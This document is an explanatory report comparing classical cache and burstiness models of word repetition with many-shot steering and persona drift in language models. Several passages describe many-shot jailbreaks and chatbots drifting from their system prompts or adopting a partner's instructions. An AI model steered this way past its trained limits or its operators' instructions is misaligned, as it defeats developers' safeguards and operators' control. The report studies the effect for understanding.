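# Cache models and word burstiness as predictors of many-shot steering in language models

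## What are word burstiness, cache models and many-shot steering?

Burstiness is the tendency of words to occur in clusters instead of evenly through a text. Someone who has just said "tortoise" is far more likely to say it again in the next minute than its overall frequency in spoken English would suggest. In the late 1980s, speech-recognition researchers began to account for this tendency with cache models, which keep a list of recently used words and raise the probability of those words.

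Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, also follow their recent text, sometimes more than their developers would like. If a prompt contains a hundred questions with answers in some peculiar style, the chatbot will often answer the next question in that style too. This effect is called many-shot steering. Over a long conversation, a chatbot can also gradually lose its original character or instructions, which researchers call persona drift. Both effects broadly resemble the behavior of a cache model, but it is much less clear whether the resemblance holds in detail.

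### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The prompt is the text that the model starts from, and the context window is the most text it can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023 to a million or more for some models by April 2024. Hundreds of examples would usually have been too long for the earlier windows.

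Training sets a model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn a text into a prediction, and these stay fixed during a conversation. Everything the current text contributes comes through attention, the central component of the transformer design that nearly all current language models use. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot as taking all earlier tokens into account when it generates a new one, but to varying degrees. A transformer looks back in this way many times in parallel. Each time, the shares of attention given to the tokens add up to one, so a larger share for one passage leaves less for the others. Whether recent tokens get larger shares has to be measured.

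Researchers report the resulting predictions as probabilities, log-odds or negative log-probabilities. Suppose a model gives some answer with a probability of 1%. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the answer divided by the probability that it doesn't, here ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. The negative log-probability is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6, and a lower value means the answer is more likely. The two numbers match in size only because 1% is small. At 99%, the log-odds is about +4.6, while the negative log-probability is about 0.01, near its minimum of zero.

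Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale. If every example in a prompt added 0.1 to the log-odds of an answer, 46 examples would raise its probability from 1% to 50%, and another 46 would raise it to 99%. The evidence would come in at a constant rate, but a plot of probability would show a slow start, a sudden rise and a flat top, which someone might mistake for an abrupt change in the model's character.

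### A rare name in a short letter

Take a few lines from a letter:

> Our neighbour Zebedee has bought a boat. Nobody on the street has seen it yet. On Saturday Zebedee asked my brother to help paint it. My brother cannot say no to Zebedee, and he is still there.

Suppose that "Zebedee" turns up once in a million words of English. A static model is a predictor, or part of one, that is fixed after training and ignores the current text, so it gives the name the same one-in-a-million probability throughout the letter. A cache model mixes that static estimate with the frequencies of recently seen words. The second "Zebedee" comes after 17 words, one of which is the name, so its recent frequency is about 6%. If the cache gets a tenth of the total weight, the mixed probability is about 0.6%, nearly six thousand times the static figure. The cache doesn't help predict the first mention of the name.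 It also doesn't raise the probability of "dinghy", which a human reader of the letter would half expect by this point.

An item becomes more probable once it has appeared in a text, an effect researchers call adaptation. The effect can be very large. Church's *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation* (2000) found that one mention of a distinctive surname such as Noriega in a news story makes a second more likely than not.

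The idea had reached speech recognition by 1988, when Kuhn, in *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, proposed that a recently used word is much more likely to recur soon than its overall frequency suggests. Kuhn's program kept a cache of up to 200 recent words for each part of speech and took a weighted average of their frequencies and a conventional model's estimates. Kuhn expected the cache to help with nouns, which carry a text's topic, but hardly at all with prepositions. In preliminary tests with a fifth of the weight on the cache, nouns became 2.3 times as probable on average, but prepositions became 5.1 times as probable. Kuhn guessed that there are so few prepositions that even a short list gives reliable frequencies. A cache can therefore improve predictions for reasons that have little to do with burstiness, and this caveat also applies when a transformer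 resembles a cache.

Words do occur in bursts, but some are much burstier than others. If a word occurred at random through a text, the gaps between its occurrences would follow an exponential curve. *Beyond word frequency* (2009), a study of about 200 million words from an online discussion group, found that this curve fits the word "also" almost perfectly (an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit) but fits "theory" badly (0.49), because "theory" comes in bursts with long lulls between them. Mentions of characters in novels also cluster. *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature* (2019) divided each book into a hundred segments and counted the mentions in each segment. Among frequently mentioned characters, the most tightly clustered was Basil Hallward, the painter in *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, who drops out of the story for long stretches and then returns to its centre.

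### Steering by example

In-context learning is a change in a model's predictions caused by its prompt alone, with no change to its weights. For example, a prompt might pair "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then end with "goodbye", and the model supplies the French. Each pair is a shot, an example question with its answer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* that the term should cover any sequence in which the earlier part helps to predict the later part. They also mention bursty training text as one possible origin of the ability. Under this broad definition, even Kuhn's cache does a little in-context learning, so the interesting disagreement is about which kind transformers do.

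Many-shot steering means shifting a model's behaviour by putting dozens to thousands of examples, called shots, in its prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) did this in a harmless form with personality questionnaires. Each questionnaire had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement. One persona, for example, is interested in science, so it would say yes to "I could spend all day in a planetarium" and no to "Physics bores me" (both statements are invented here). The researchers filled the prompt with up to 128 questions, each with an in-character answer, then added a new question and measured the probability that the model would answer it in character.

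The in-character answer is yes for half the statements and no for the other half, so a model that just repeated the more common answer would do no better than chance.

A many-shot jailbreak steers a model towards behaviour that its developers trained it to avoid for safety. Anthropic found that jailbreaks and performance on harmless tasks both improve with the number of shots according to power laws. This is some reason to think that a questionnaire about science can serve as a proxy for jailbreaks.

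### A character who fades

Persona drift can occur without a collection of examples. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), language models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. The same models rated the student's visible symptoms after every four turns on a scale from 0 to 54. In the 200 conversations without intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last, after 28 turns. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, so the drift is not limited to older models. It also occurs outside role-play. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations on long coding sessions and found drift across model families, though to very different degrees.

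Li and colleagues had earlier set two copies of the same chatbot talking to each other, each with its own system prompt (opening text that tells a chatbot how to behave, such as "Always reply in French"). Over eight rounds, the chatbots followed their instructions less and less. More surprisingly, the chatbot under test began to follow the instruction given only to its partner, presumably because the partner's replies were full of examples of it. This is the result that most resembles a cache model.

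Drift can start from a character in the prompt, as with the student, or from the personality that the provider specified, which is how *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses the term. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model gets this default personality. The model first learns to play many characters through next-token prediction on a huge body of text, because it has to predict what each of them might say. Later training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful Assistant. In this account, drift is a shift from the Assistant towards other characters.

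### The hypothesis and four tests

The hypothesis is that transformers adapt to recent text as a cache does, and that this adaptation produces many-shot steering and persona drift. The first part could be true even if the second is false. For example, a transformer might use something very like a cache for names such as Zebedee but answer personality questionnaires through a different mechanism.

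No published study seems to have fitted a classical cache model to many-shot or drift data, so this report compares published formulas with published measurements, using four tests.

1. The shape of the curve. Each classical model implies a definite curve for how an item's probability rises as occurrences pile up. The measured effect of adding shots either follows such a curve or it doesn't.
2. Sensitivity to order. A plain cache only counts, so shuffling the shots should change nothing. If older items fade from the cache, the last few shots should matter most.
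3. Transfer to new content. A cache can raise only what has already occurred. In the science questionnaire "yes" and "no" have each occurred about half the time, which leaves a cache of single words near 50% on a new question, however many shots came before.
4. The direction of drift. A cache pulls towards whatever fills the recent text. A chatbot that takes up its partner's instruction fits this well. The fading student is more awkward, since half the turns in the conversation were the student's own and a cache should have helped to keep the character going. Lu and colleagues found that coding and other bounded tasks keep models in the Assistant character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own workings tend to draw them out of it, so the subject of a conversation matters as well as its length.

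Transfer seems to be the hardest of these tests for a cache model to pass. The shape of the curve is probably the easiest, because many mechanisms produce curves that rise and then flatten.

### What would count as overweighting

A hundred examples can change how a model answers. Judging whether the model gives recent context too much weight requires a standard, because a good predictor also changes its estimates as it goes. *Variation of word frequencies in Russian literary texts* (2015) explains burstiness this way: a word's frequency varies from text to text, so one occurrence is evidence about how common the word is in this particular text. A reader who still thought "Zebedee" was a one-in-a-million word by the third sentence of the letter above would be giving the context too little weight.

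The right weight for recent context depends on how the sequence was produced. After five heads in a row from a coin known to be fair, the chance of a sixth is still 50%. If the coin's bias is unknown and every bias was equally likely beforehand, the chance is 6/7, or about 86%. Overweighting means giving recent context more weight than an ideal predictor that knew how such sequences arise would give it. This standard covers only prediction, so a model could meet it and still do something its developers had trained it not to do.

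Bigelow and colleagues compare language models with an ideal learner, for which every in-character answer adds the same amount of evidence, so 100 shots carry 100 times the evidence of one. To match the language models, they had to assume that evidence grows more slowly, as the number of shots raised to a power below one. With a power of one half, for example, 100 shots would carry only ten times the evidence of one. Each further shot moves the models less than the one before, so late in a long prompt they seem to gain less evidence from each new example than the ideal learner would, even when the examples together have completely reversed their answers. The comparison assumes that the hundredth answer is as informative as the first, which is open to doubt when a questionnaire keeps testing the same trait.

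## How strongly does one use of a word predict another?

Kuhn's cache rested on a guess that recently used words tend to come back. Church measured how often they do, using stories from the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. The method assumes almost nothing about how people write. Church cut every story into two equal halves and counted the stories in which a given word appeared in both halves, in only one, or in neither. For "hostages" in 1990, the counts were:

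| | In the second half | Not in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| In the first half | 638 | 505 |
| Not in the first half | 557 | 76,787 |

Of the 1,143 stories with "hostages" in the first half, 638 also had it in the second, an adapted probability of 0.56. The word appeared in the second half of 1,195 of the 78,487 stories overall, so its prior probability is about 0.015. Seeing "hostages" in the first half therefore makes it about 37 times as likely in the second. Its absence from the first half is weaker evidence, lowering the probability to 0.007, about half the prior.

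These probabilities are for half a story, so comparing them with a language model's next-word probabilities requires a rough conversion. Church and Gale, in *Inverse Document Frequency (IDF)*, used a 1989 AP collection that works out to about 585 words per story. If the 1990 stories were similar in length and the word was equally likely at every position in the second half, 0.56 corresponds to about 1 in 360 at each position, and the prior to about 1 in 19,000.

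To check whether splitting the stories into equal halves produced the effect, Church tried cuts from 5% to 95% of the way through. The adapted probability changed by about a factor of two, which is small compared with a factor of 37. Another method uses whole stories and divides the number that contain a word at least twice (df2) by the number that contain it at least once (df1). This ratio, df2/df1, is the chance of a second mention given a first, and it was usually within a factor of two of the other estimate.

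The chance p that a story mentioned Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian ruler whom US forces captured in January 1990, was about 0.006. If mentions were independent, the chance of two would be about p², or 0.000036, which is roughly three stories in a year's output of 80,000. But once a story has mentioned him, the chance of another mention is about 0.75, so the chance of two is 0.75p, or 0.0045, which is about 360 stories. Church summarizes this by saying that the chance of two Noriegas is closer to p/2 than to p². The ½ is only a rule of thumb for words whose chance of recurring is around one half.

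### Content matters more than frequency

Not all words behave like "Noriega". These are some of Church's figures for 1990, with the ratio between the two probabilities added:

| Word | Prior | Adapted probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristide | 0.0006 | 0.90 | 1,500 |
| Noriega | 0.0079 | 0.71 | 90 |
| Kennedy | 0.012 | 0.27 | 23 |
| except | 0.016 | 0.049 | 3 |
| George | 0.025 | 0.11 | 4 |
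| John | 0.068 | 0.18 | 3 |

"Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but a first "Kennedy" is much better evidence of a second. A story that mentions a Kennedy is often about one, whereas "except" can appear in a story on any topic. A distinctive surname is also far better evidence of its own repetition than an ordinary first name is. Sarkar, Garthwaite and De Roeck (2005), in *A Bayesian mixture model for term re-occurrence and burstiness*, suggest that this is because a report may give George Bush's full name once, near the beginning, and then call him Bush.

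The prior in this table varies by a factor of more than a hundred, and the rarest word has the highest adapted probability. To check the pattern across the whole vocabulary, Church grouped words by the number of stories they appeared in and used a second year of news to make the estimates for rare words more reliable. The chance of a first mention necessarily rose steeply with a word's frequency, but the chances of a second and third mention hardly depended on it. For example, "Aristide" became about six times as common in AP stories between 1990 and 1991, while its adapted probability fell from 0.90 to 0.77.

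Church says that an additive cache, such as Kuhn's, has trouble with both the size of adaptation and its pattern across words. Suppose a cache holds 200 words and has a tenth of the total weight. One mention of a word then adds 0.0005 to its probability at every position until it leaves the cache, which gives about a 10% chance of a repeat within 200 words. The cache ignores a word's content, so this increase is the same for "Kennedy" and "except", and a larger weight that suited "Kennedy" would make the error for "except" worse. The complaint about frequency seems less serious for rare words, because the cache adds so much more than the static estimate that the total barely depends on frequency.

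### Why a constant rate fails

The simplest account of word counts gives each word a constant rate. If a word occurs θ times per story on average and every mention is independent, the number of mentions k in a story follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−θ) θ^k / k!

Church and Gale tested this on "boycott" and "somewhat", each of which occurred about a thousand times in the 85,432 news stories from 1989. Under a Poisson distribution, two uses of "boycott" would seldom fall in the same story, so its 1,009 uses would be spread over about 1,003 stories. They were in only 676. The 1,013 uses of "somewhat" were in 979 stories, close to the expected 1,007. Among 53 words with nearly equal frequency, the number of stories containing each word ranged from 435 for "governors" to 986 for "noting". Words whose uses were concentrated in fewer stories in 1989 generally showed the same pattern in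 the neighbouring years.

The assumption of a constant rate θ is weak because a story about a boycott uses the word often, while most other stories almost never use it. In *Poisson mixtures*, Church and Gale (1995) let θ vary from story to story, which allows for differences in topic, author and genre without identifying them. They report that such mixtures give better estimates of adaptation and of how much a word's count varies between documents. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive quantities, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution.

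Slava Katz, a speech and language researcher, proposed an especially simple mixture. A share q of the stories is relevant to the word, the others never use it, and the relevant ones use it m times on average. For k of one or more, the formula is

P(k) = q/(m + 1) × (m/(m + 1))^k

Each additional mention multiplies the probability by m/(m + 1), so once a word has appeared in a story, this is the chance that it appears again, however many times it has already been used. Fitting the formula takes only two counts, because m is the number of uses divided by the number of stories containing the word, minus one. For "boycott", m is 1,009/676 − 1, or about 0.49, and the chance of a repeat is 33%. For "somewhat", the chance is about 3%. Under a Poisson distribution, it would be about 0.6% for both words, so even "somewhat", whose counts look almost random, repeats more often than a constant rate would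 predict.

In this simple mixture, a word mentioned twice is no more likely to appear again than a word mentioned once. That seems too rigid, since a writer may mention something once in passing but seldom does so four times. *Distribution of content words and phrases in text and language modelling* (Katz, 1996) studied technical terms in about 13,000 documents totalling 100 million words. Katz wanted parameters that a researcher could observe directly instead of fitting to the data. As Sarkar and colleagues describe it, his model of bursts within a document uses three: the chance that a term occurs at all, the chance that it occurs again after the first time, and the chance that it occurs again after two or more. In this model, a repeat can mark the term as a topic of the document, but a single mention does not.

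Counts of a word in each story can't show whether a writer repeats it because of the topic or because they just used it, though both probably happen. A Poisson mixture and a Pólya urn can produce the same negative binomial distribution. In a Poisson mixture, mentions don't influence each other, and the first "boycott" is only evidence of what sort of story this is. In a Pólya urn, every use of a word directly raises the chance of the next.

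The hidden causes don't have to be topics in the ordinary sense. In *Know thy corpus!*, Sharoff (2020) looked for bursts in web collections of the kind used to train language models. "Library" occurs fairly evenly across a collection of British web pages, except in programming manuals, which use it repeatedly to mean a code library. Capping such bursts cut the word's count from 375,084 to 277,385.

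### The gaps between uses

The counts also ignore distance. Katz's model treats two uses of a word the same whether they are in adjacent sentences or at opposite ends of a story, but a cache probably doesn't. Sarkar and colleagues used a random 1% of a collection of AP stories to estimate two typical gaps between uses of each word, one outside bursts and one within them. For "Noriega", the gaps were about 86,000 words outside a burst and 57 within one. The gaps for "except" were about 22,000 and 8,500 words, and for "the" both were about 16. "She" was burstier than the researchers expected of such a common word, with gaps of 1,700 and 41, presumably because reporters who introduce a woman keep writing about her.

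Two typical gaps imply two timescales. *Beyond word frequency* instead describes the gaps with a single curve, the stretched exponential. The share of gaps longer than t words is

F(t) = exp(−a t^c)

where c lies between 0 and 1, and the word's overall frequency fixes a once c is known. With c = 1 this is the ordinary exponential curve of a word used at random. A smaller c means more very short gaps and more very long ones, which is to say more burstiness. The chance that the word returns exactly t words after its last use, if it hasn't returned sooner, is then

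a c t^(−(1 − c))

This is a power law in the distance. The decay exponent β is therefore 1 − c (the study writes β for what is c here). Its two example words, "theory" and "also", both occur about once in 820 words in the online discussion group, but c is 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also". Putting these values into the formula gives the following chances of the word coming next:

| Distance since the last use | theory | also |
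|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1 in 265 | 1 in 590 |
| 5,000 words | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 1,180 |

When the earlier use is 5,000 words back instead of 50, "theory" is about twelve times less likely to appear, while "also" is still about half as likely. By contrast, a fixed discount factor would shrink the influence of an earlier use by the same proportion with every word, leaving almost nothing after a few thousand words.

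The stretched exponential fits well, with a median R² of 0.993 for the 2,128 most common words in the group. It also closely fitted frequent words in *War and Peace*, Newton's *Principia* and the 2008 US presidential debates. For a cache, the formula has two limits. At distances below about 50 words, grammar and local phrasing dominate and each word has its own pattern. The formula also depends only on the most recent use, whereas a cache counts several. It therefore treats gaps as independent. In real text, short gaps tend to follow short gaps, although the correlation between neighbouring gaps is usually below 0.2.

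The value of c depends on the kind of word. The study sorted words into four classes, in order of increasing abstraction: names of things ("Darwin"), ordinary predicates ("blue", "die"), words such as "believe" and "everyone", and highly abstract operators such as "hence" and "supposedly". Names were the burstiest and abstract operators the least bursty. According to the researchers, a word like "hence" works the same way whatever the subject is, so changes of subject affect it less. Verbs in the class of "believe" were less bursty than nouns of matching frequency in 103 of 116 pairs. A word's burstiness also doesn't simply reflect how common the thing it refers to is. Oxygen is everywhere, but "oxygen" was among the burstiest words in the group, with c at about 0.25.

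Frequency accounted for 26% of the variation in c here, against 32% for word class. Church found that adaptation hardly depends on frequency, but that study measured whether a word comes back at all within a news story, while c describes the whole spread of gaps over more than twenty years of discussion, and only for words with over 10,000 uses. The review *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) also measured burstiness from gaps and found no obvious relation with frequency. Frequency seems to be a poor substitute for measuring burstiness, though it may still have some effect.

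### Related words that have not yet occurred

In the cases so far, a word became more likely only after it had appeared. Other words can also make it more likely. For example, if speech-recognition software has to choose between "peace" and "piece" in a report about negotiations, the report's other words make the choice fairly easy, even if "peace" hasn't appeared yet.

Church tested this by treating the first half of each story as a search query. A search engine returned the most similar stories, about 10 or 100 of them depending on the version. Church called a word a neighbour if it appeared in these stories but not in the first half of the original. "Peace" in 1991 gave the following results:

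| Status of "peace" | Stories | Stories with "peace" in the second half | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first half | 4,285 | 2,125 | 50% |
| A neighbour | 23,995 | 1,479 | 6.2% |
| Neither | 52,541 | 484 | 0.9% |

"Peace" was nearly seven times as likely to appear when it was a neighbour as when it had no such connection with the story. Use in the first half made it another eight times as likely. The 6.2% rate for neighbours compares with 2.6% for all stories that hadn't already used the word. The average for all stories was higher, at 5.1%, because it included those that had. "Except" gained much less from being a neighbour, 1.8% against 1.2%, as one would expect of a word with so little connection to any subject.

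Words that appeared in more of the similar stories adapted more, though still less than words the story had already used. The first half of a report on job cuts at Boeing contained "layoffs", "notices" and "cuts" but not "laid-off". Church's method made "laid-off" about 35 times as likely in the second half as its overall frequency would suggest. It made "arms" about a tenth as likely, which fit a report that had nothing to do with weapons. The method did best on lists of cities with their temperatures, and worst on summaries of the day's news, where the second half is almost never about the same subject as the first. Church concluded that a predictor should ignore the history after a major change of topic, which an ordinary cache cannot detect.

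Words with related meanings also cluster over much longer stretches. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, represented each word in 28 books as a list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. They left out each book's hundred most common words and any word used fewer than five times. For each book, they found the 20 directions along which its vocabulary varied most. One direction in *War and Peace* had "regiment", "infantry" and "cavalry" at one end and "really", "yourself" and "feel" at the other. For each direction, they marked the 5% of word positions nearest one end and measured how unevenly the marks were spaced by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between them by the mean gap. The result for the military direction was 1.875, compared with about 0.975 for marks placed at random.

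All 20 semantic directions were burstier in all 28 books than in the same words shuffled, by 26% on average. The excess ranged from 15% in *Wuthering Heights* to 44% in *Island Life*, Alfred Russel Wallace's book on the distribution of species. It was larger in the eight works of non-fiction than in the novels, perhaps because expository chapters stay on topic, though eight famous books are a small sample. A stricter comparison text, which kept the long-range pattern of common and rare words but not the arrangement of meanings, had almost the same burstiness as the shuffled text. Correlations along the semantic directions were often still detectable 100 retained words apart, or roughly 300 words apart in the original.

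This fits the idea that whole subjects come in bursts, but some of the effect must be plain repetition. "Regiment" followed by "regiment" counts the same as "regiment" followed by "cavalry", and shuffling destroys both patterns. Church's neighbours are better evidence that related words can raise each other's probability, because Church excluded every word that had already appeared in the first half of the story.

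## What learning curve does each classical model predict?

Suppose a prompt contains n shots that all show the same behaviour, such as answering in character. A classical model of word repetition can treat the behaviour as a word and each shot as one more occurrence of it. The model's formula then gives the probability that the next answer shows the behaviour, and plotting this probability against n gives a learning curve. The worked example in this section starts from a probability of 1%, or a log-odds of about −4.6. Researchers devised these models for word counts, so applying the formulas to shots is an analogy, but it gives predictions specific enough to be proved wrong.

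### Caches in speech recognition

Kuhn and de Mori (1990) presented the cache model in a journal article, *A cache-based natural language model for speech recognition*. Kuhn (1988) had already tested a full version, with separate caches for 19 parts of speech, in a master's thesis, *A Cache-Based Natural Language Model for Speech Recognition*. The model is named after the cache in computer hardware, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

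Researchers compared such models by their perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A perplexity of 100 is equivalent to choosing among 100 equally likely words at each step, so lower is better. In the thesis, adding a cache reduced perplexity from 332 to 107 on about 230,000 words of British prose. Kuhn's static model predicted the part of speech of the next word and then used overall word frequencies within it, which left a lot for a cache to improve. The figure is a poor guide to what a cache normally achieves, because no later cache described here came close to a threefold reduction, and Kuhn and de Mori later published *Corrections to "A Cache-Based Language Model for Speech Recognition"* (1992).

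*A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition* (Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues at IBM, 1991) added a cache to a stronger static model, which predicted each word from the two before it. The cache counted recent pairs and triples of words as well as single words. On seven documents dictated at an insurance company, the cache reduced perplexity by 23%, from 262 to 202. On text that the static model already predicted well, the reduction was as small as 8%.

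The IBM team also measured recognition errors on 14 dictated memos and emails, emptying the cache before each one. The cache cut errors by 6.1% in the first hundred words, 4.7% in the third hundred and 23.8% after the first 500. The weight on the cache was 0.2 throughout, so the growing benefit must have come from what the cache contained. The 14 documents totaled only about 5,000 words, so few of them can have been long enough to contribute to the last figure.

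A plain cache gives a word the same influence whether it occurred 5 or 500 words ago. Clarkson and Robinson found this implausible, and in *Language Model Adaptation Using Mixtures and an Exponentially Decaying Cache* (1997) they tried a cache in which a word's influence shrinks by a constant proportion with each word that follows. The best rate was about 0.5% per word, which halves a word's influence after about 139 words. Perplexity fell 14%, from 165.5 to 141.8. The best plain cache, which held 500 words, reached 144.7, so most of the gain came from the cache itself rather than the decay.

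Clarkson and Robinson also clustered their training text by topic, built a model for each cluster and adjusted the models' weights as they moved through a text. This reduced perplexity by up to 24%, or by 30% when combined with the decaying cache. Identifying a text's topic and raising the probability of its recent words therefore seem to improve predictions in partly separate ways.

### A fixed cache weight sets a ceiling

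All these caches use linear interpolation, which is a weighted average of two probabilities. If λ is the weight on the cache, p₀ is the static probability of the behaviour and c is the behaviour's share of the cache, then

p = (1 − λ) p₀ + λ c

The share c can't exceed 1, so p can't exceed (1 − λ) p₀ + λ. With p₀ at 1% and IBM's cache weight of λ = 0.2, p can't exceed 0.208 however many shots the prompt contains, and the negative log-probability never falls below about 1.57. For p to reach 90%, the cache would need about 90% of the weight.

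How the probability reaches the ceiling depends on whether the cache starts full or empty. If it starts full of other material and has room for K items, each shot replaces one of them, and p rises in a straight line until the Kth shot. If it starts empty and c is a share of whatever it holds, the first shot raises c from 0 to 1 and later shots add nothing. Kuhn's caches began to contribute only once they held five words, which would delay the jump until the fifth shot. The straight rise and the single jump both differ from the gradual flattening usually called a learning curve.

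The published weights vary widely. The IBM team fitted values between 0.07 and 0.28, depending on the static model and the size of the cache. Kuhn fitted a separate weight for each part of speech, getting 0.40 for singular nouns, 0.92 for prepositions and almost 1 for the pair "he" and "she". Kuhn's weights apply only after the model has predicted the part of speech, so they aren't directly comparable with IBM's.

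The ceiling also depends on the cache weight λ staying fixed. Clarkson and Robinson recalculated λ after every tenth of a text, choosing the value that would have best predicted the text so far. If every shot in a prompt shows the same behaviour, a cache predicts each shot after the first better than the static model does, so the best λ would move towards 1 and the ceiling would disappear.

### The Pólya urn

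A Pólya urn has this growing weight built in. Imagine an urn with a balls for the behaviour and b balls for its absence. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The starting numbers are pseudo-counts, a prior belief expressed as imaginary earlier observations, and they needn't be whole numbers. After n shots that all show the behaviour, its probability is

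p = (a + n) / (a + b + n)

The worked example uses a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, so the prior probability is 0.1/10, or 1%. One shot raises it to 1.1/11, or 10%. Ten shots raise it to 50.5%, 100 shots to 91%, and 980 shots to 99%.

The odds, p/(1 − p), are (a + n)/b, so every shot adds 1/9.9, or about 0.1, to the odds. The log-odds therefore rise with the logarithm of n, and each doubling of the number of shots eventually adds about 0.69. The first shot adds 2.4 to the log-odds, but the hundredth adds only 0.01. If a learner instead gained the same amount of log-odds from every shot, its log-odds would rise in a straight line with n.

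The negative log-probability is ln(1 + b/(a + n)). Once n is much larger than b, this is close to b/n, so ten times as many shots reduce it to a tenth. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, and here the slope settles at −1. It takes a while to get there. Between 1 and 10 shots, the average slope in the worked example is −0.53, between 10 and 100 it is −0.86, and between 100 and 1,000 it is −0.98. A researcher who had measured only the first ten or twenty shots could fit a power law with a shot exponent near one half to data from a plain urn. (The shot exponent here is the power with which the negative log-probability falls.)

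The same formula is a cache in disguise. Cummins, Paik and Lv (2015), in *A Pólya Urn Document Language Model for Improved Information Retrieval*, describe a standard method from search engines that mixes a document's own word frequencies with those of the whole collection. The collection's weight is μ/(μ + d), where μ is the total of the pseudo-counts and d is the document's length in words. Replacing μ with a + b and d with n gives the urn:

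p = (a + b)/(a + b + n) × p₀ + n/(a + b + n) × 1

In the worked example, the weight on the recent evidence is 50% after 10 shots and 91% after 100. Kuhn considered letting the cache's weight grow as the cache filled, but kept it constant for simplicity. Rosenfeld and Huang, in *Improvements in Stochastic Language Modeling*, tried weights that depended on the amount of preceding text, and were surprised to find no improvement. Their adaptive component mostly used pairs of related words, so this result doesn't test the urn directly, but it is a reason not to assume that a growing weight always predicts text better.

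The total a + b matters as much as the prior probability. Search engines often set this total, μ, to about 2,000. With that value and the same 1% prior, ten shots would raise the probability only to 1.5%, instead of 50.5%. The urn alone therefore predicts the shape of the curve but not how many shots it takes to steer a model, because the pseudo-counts stretch the curve along the horizontal axis.

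### One colour for every word

Madsen, Kauchak and Elkan (2005), in *Modeling Word Burstiness Using the Dirichlet Distribution*, used an urn with a colour for every word in the vocabulary. They described it in a way that involves no reinforcement at all. For each document, the model first draws a complete set of word probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over such sets. It then draws every word of the document independently, using those probabilities. Someone reading the document doesn't know which set the model drew, and averaging over all the possible sets gives

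P(next word is w) = (a_w + x_w) / (A + N)

where a_w is the word's pseudo-count, x_w is its number of occurrences so far, A is the total of all the pseudo-counts and N is the number of words so far. This model is called the Dirichlet compound multinomial. With only two colours it reduces to the urn in the worked example.

Smaller pseudo-counts make words burstier. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with three words whose pseudo-counts are 0.44, 0.25 and 0.31, which add up to 1. By the formula, one occurrence of the first word raises its probability from 44% to 1.44/2, or 72%. With pseudo-counts about nine times as large, the same occurrence raises it only to 49%. As the pseudo-counts grow without limit, the model's word probabilities become constant.

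On posts from 20 internet newsgroups, Madsen and colleagues measured a perplexity of 2,609 for this model and 5,311 for constant word probabilities. They had removed the 500 most common words, which constant probabilities describe fairly well. The improvement came from one extra parameter, A, which sets the burstiness of the whole vocabulary.

In the urn model, a_w is tiny for any rare word, so a first occurrence raises the word's probability to about 1/(A + N), whatever the word is. This agrees with Church's finding that adaptation hardly depends on frequency, but it can't reproduce the difference in adaptation between "Kennedy" and "except". *Modelling Word Burstiness in Natural Language* (2017) also notes that the model treats all words as equally bursty. It describes a more general urn, in which a table specifies how many balls of each colour to add after each draw.

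*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) discusses the version in which each word has its own amount of reinforcement. If each shot adds r balls instead of one, the worked example becomes (a + rn)/(a + b + rn). An ordinary urn with pseudo-counts a/r and b/r gives the same curve, so we can't tell from shots that all show one behaviour whether that behaviour is unusually bursty or just has a weak prior against it.

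The urn is also the ideal predictor for some sequences. Franchini notes that it gives the same probabilities as drawing a coin's bias from a beta distribution, the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet, and then tossing that coin repeatedly. The coin with unknown bias that came up heads five times in a row is an urn with a = b = 1, so the chance of heads on the next toss is (1 + 5)/(2 + 5) = 6/7. An urn therefore overweights a prompt only if behaviours vary less between texts than its pseudo-counts assume.

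### Discounting older shots

In an urn, the first shot counts as much as the last. A discount factor γ removes this equality, because each new shot multiplies the weight of every earlier one by γ. After n shots, their total weight is

E = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1) = (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

This total never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, any number of shots weighs less than ten fresh ones.

The effect of discounting depends on whether the prior's pseudo-counts keep their full weight. If they do, the probability is (a + E)/(a + b + E), which levels off. In the worked example with γ = 0.9, it is 0.40 after 10 shots and 0.47 after 20, with a ceiling of 10.1/20, or 0.505. An ordinary urn reaches 0.505 after 10 shots and keeps rising. Reaching 99% with discounting would require a total weight of 980, and so a discount factor of about 0.999.

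If the discount applies to the prior as well, the plateau disappears. The pseudo-counts shrink to aγ^n and bγ^n, and the probability becomes

p = (aγ^n + E) / ((a + b)γ^n + E)

With the worked example's numbers, this simplifies to 1 − 0.99 × 0.9^n. The probability is 0.65 after 10 shots, 0.88 after 20 and 0.99997 after 100. In general, the gap between the probability and 1 eventually shrinks by a factor of γ with every shot.

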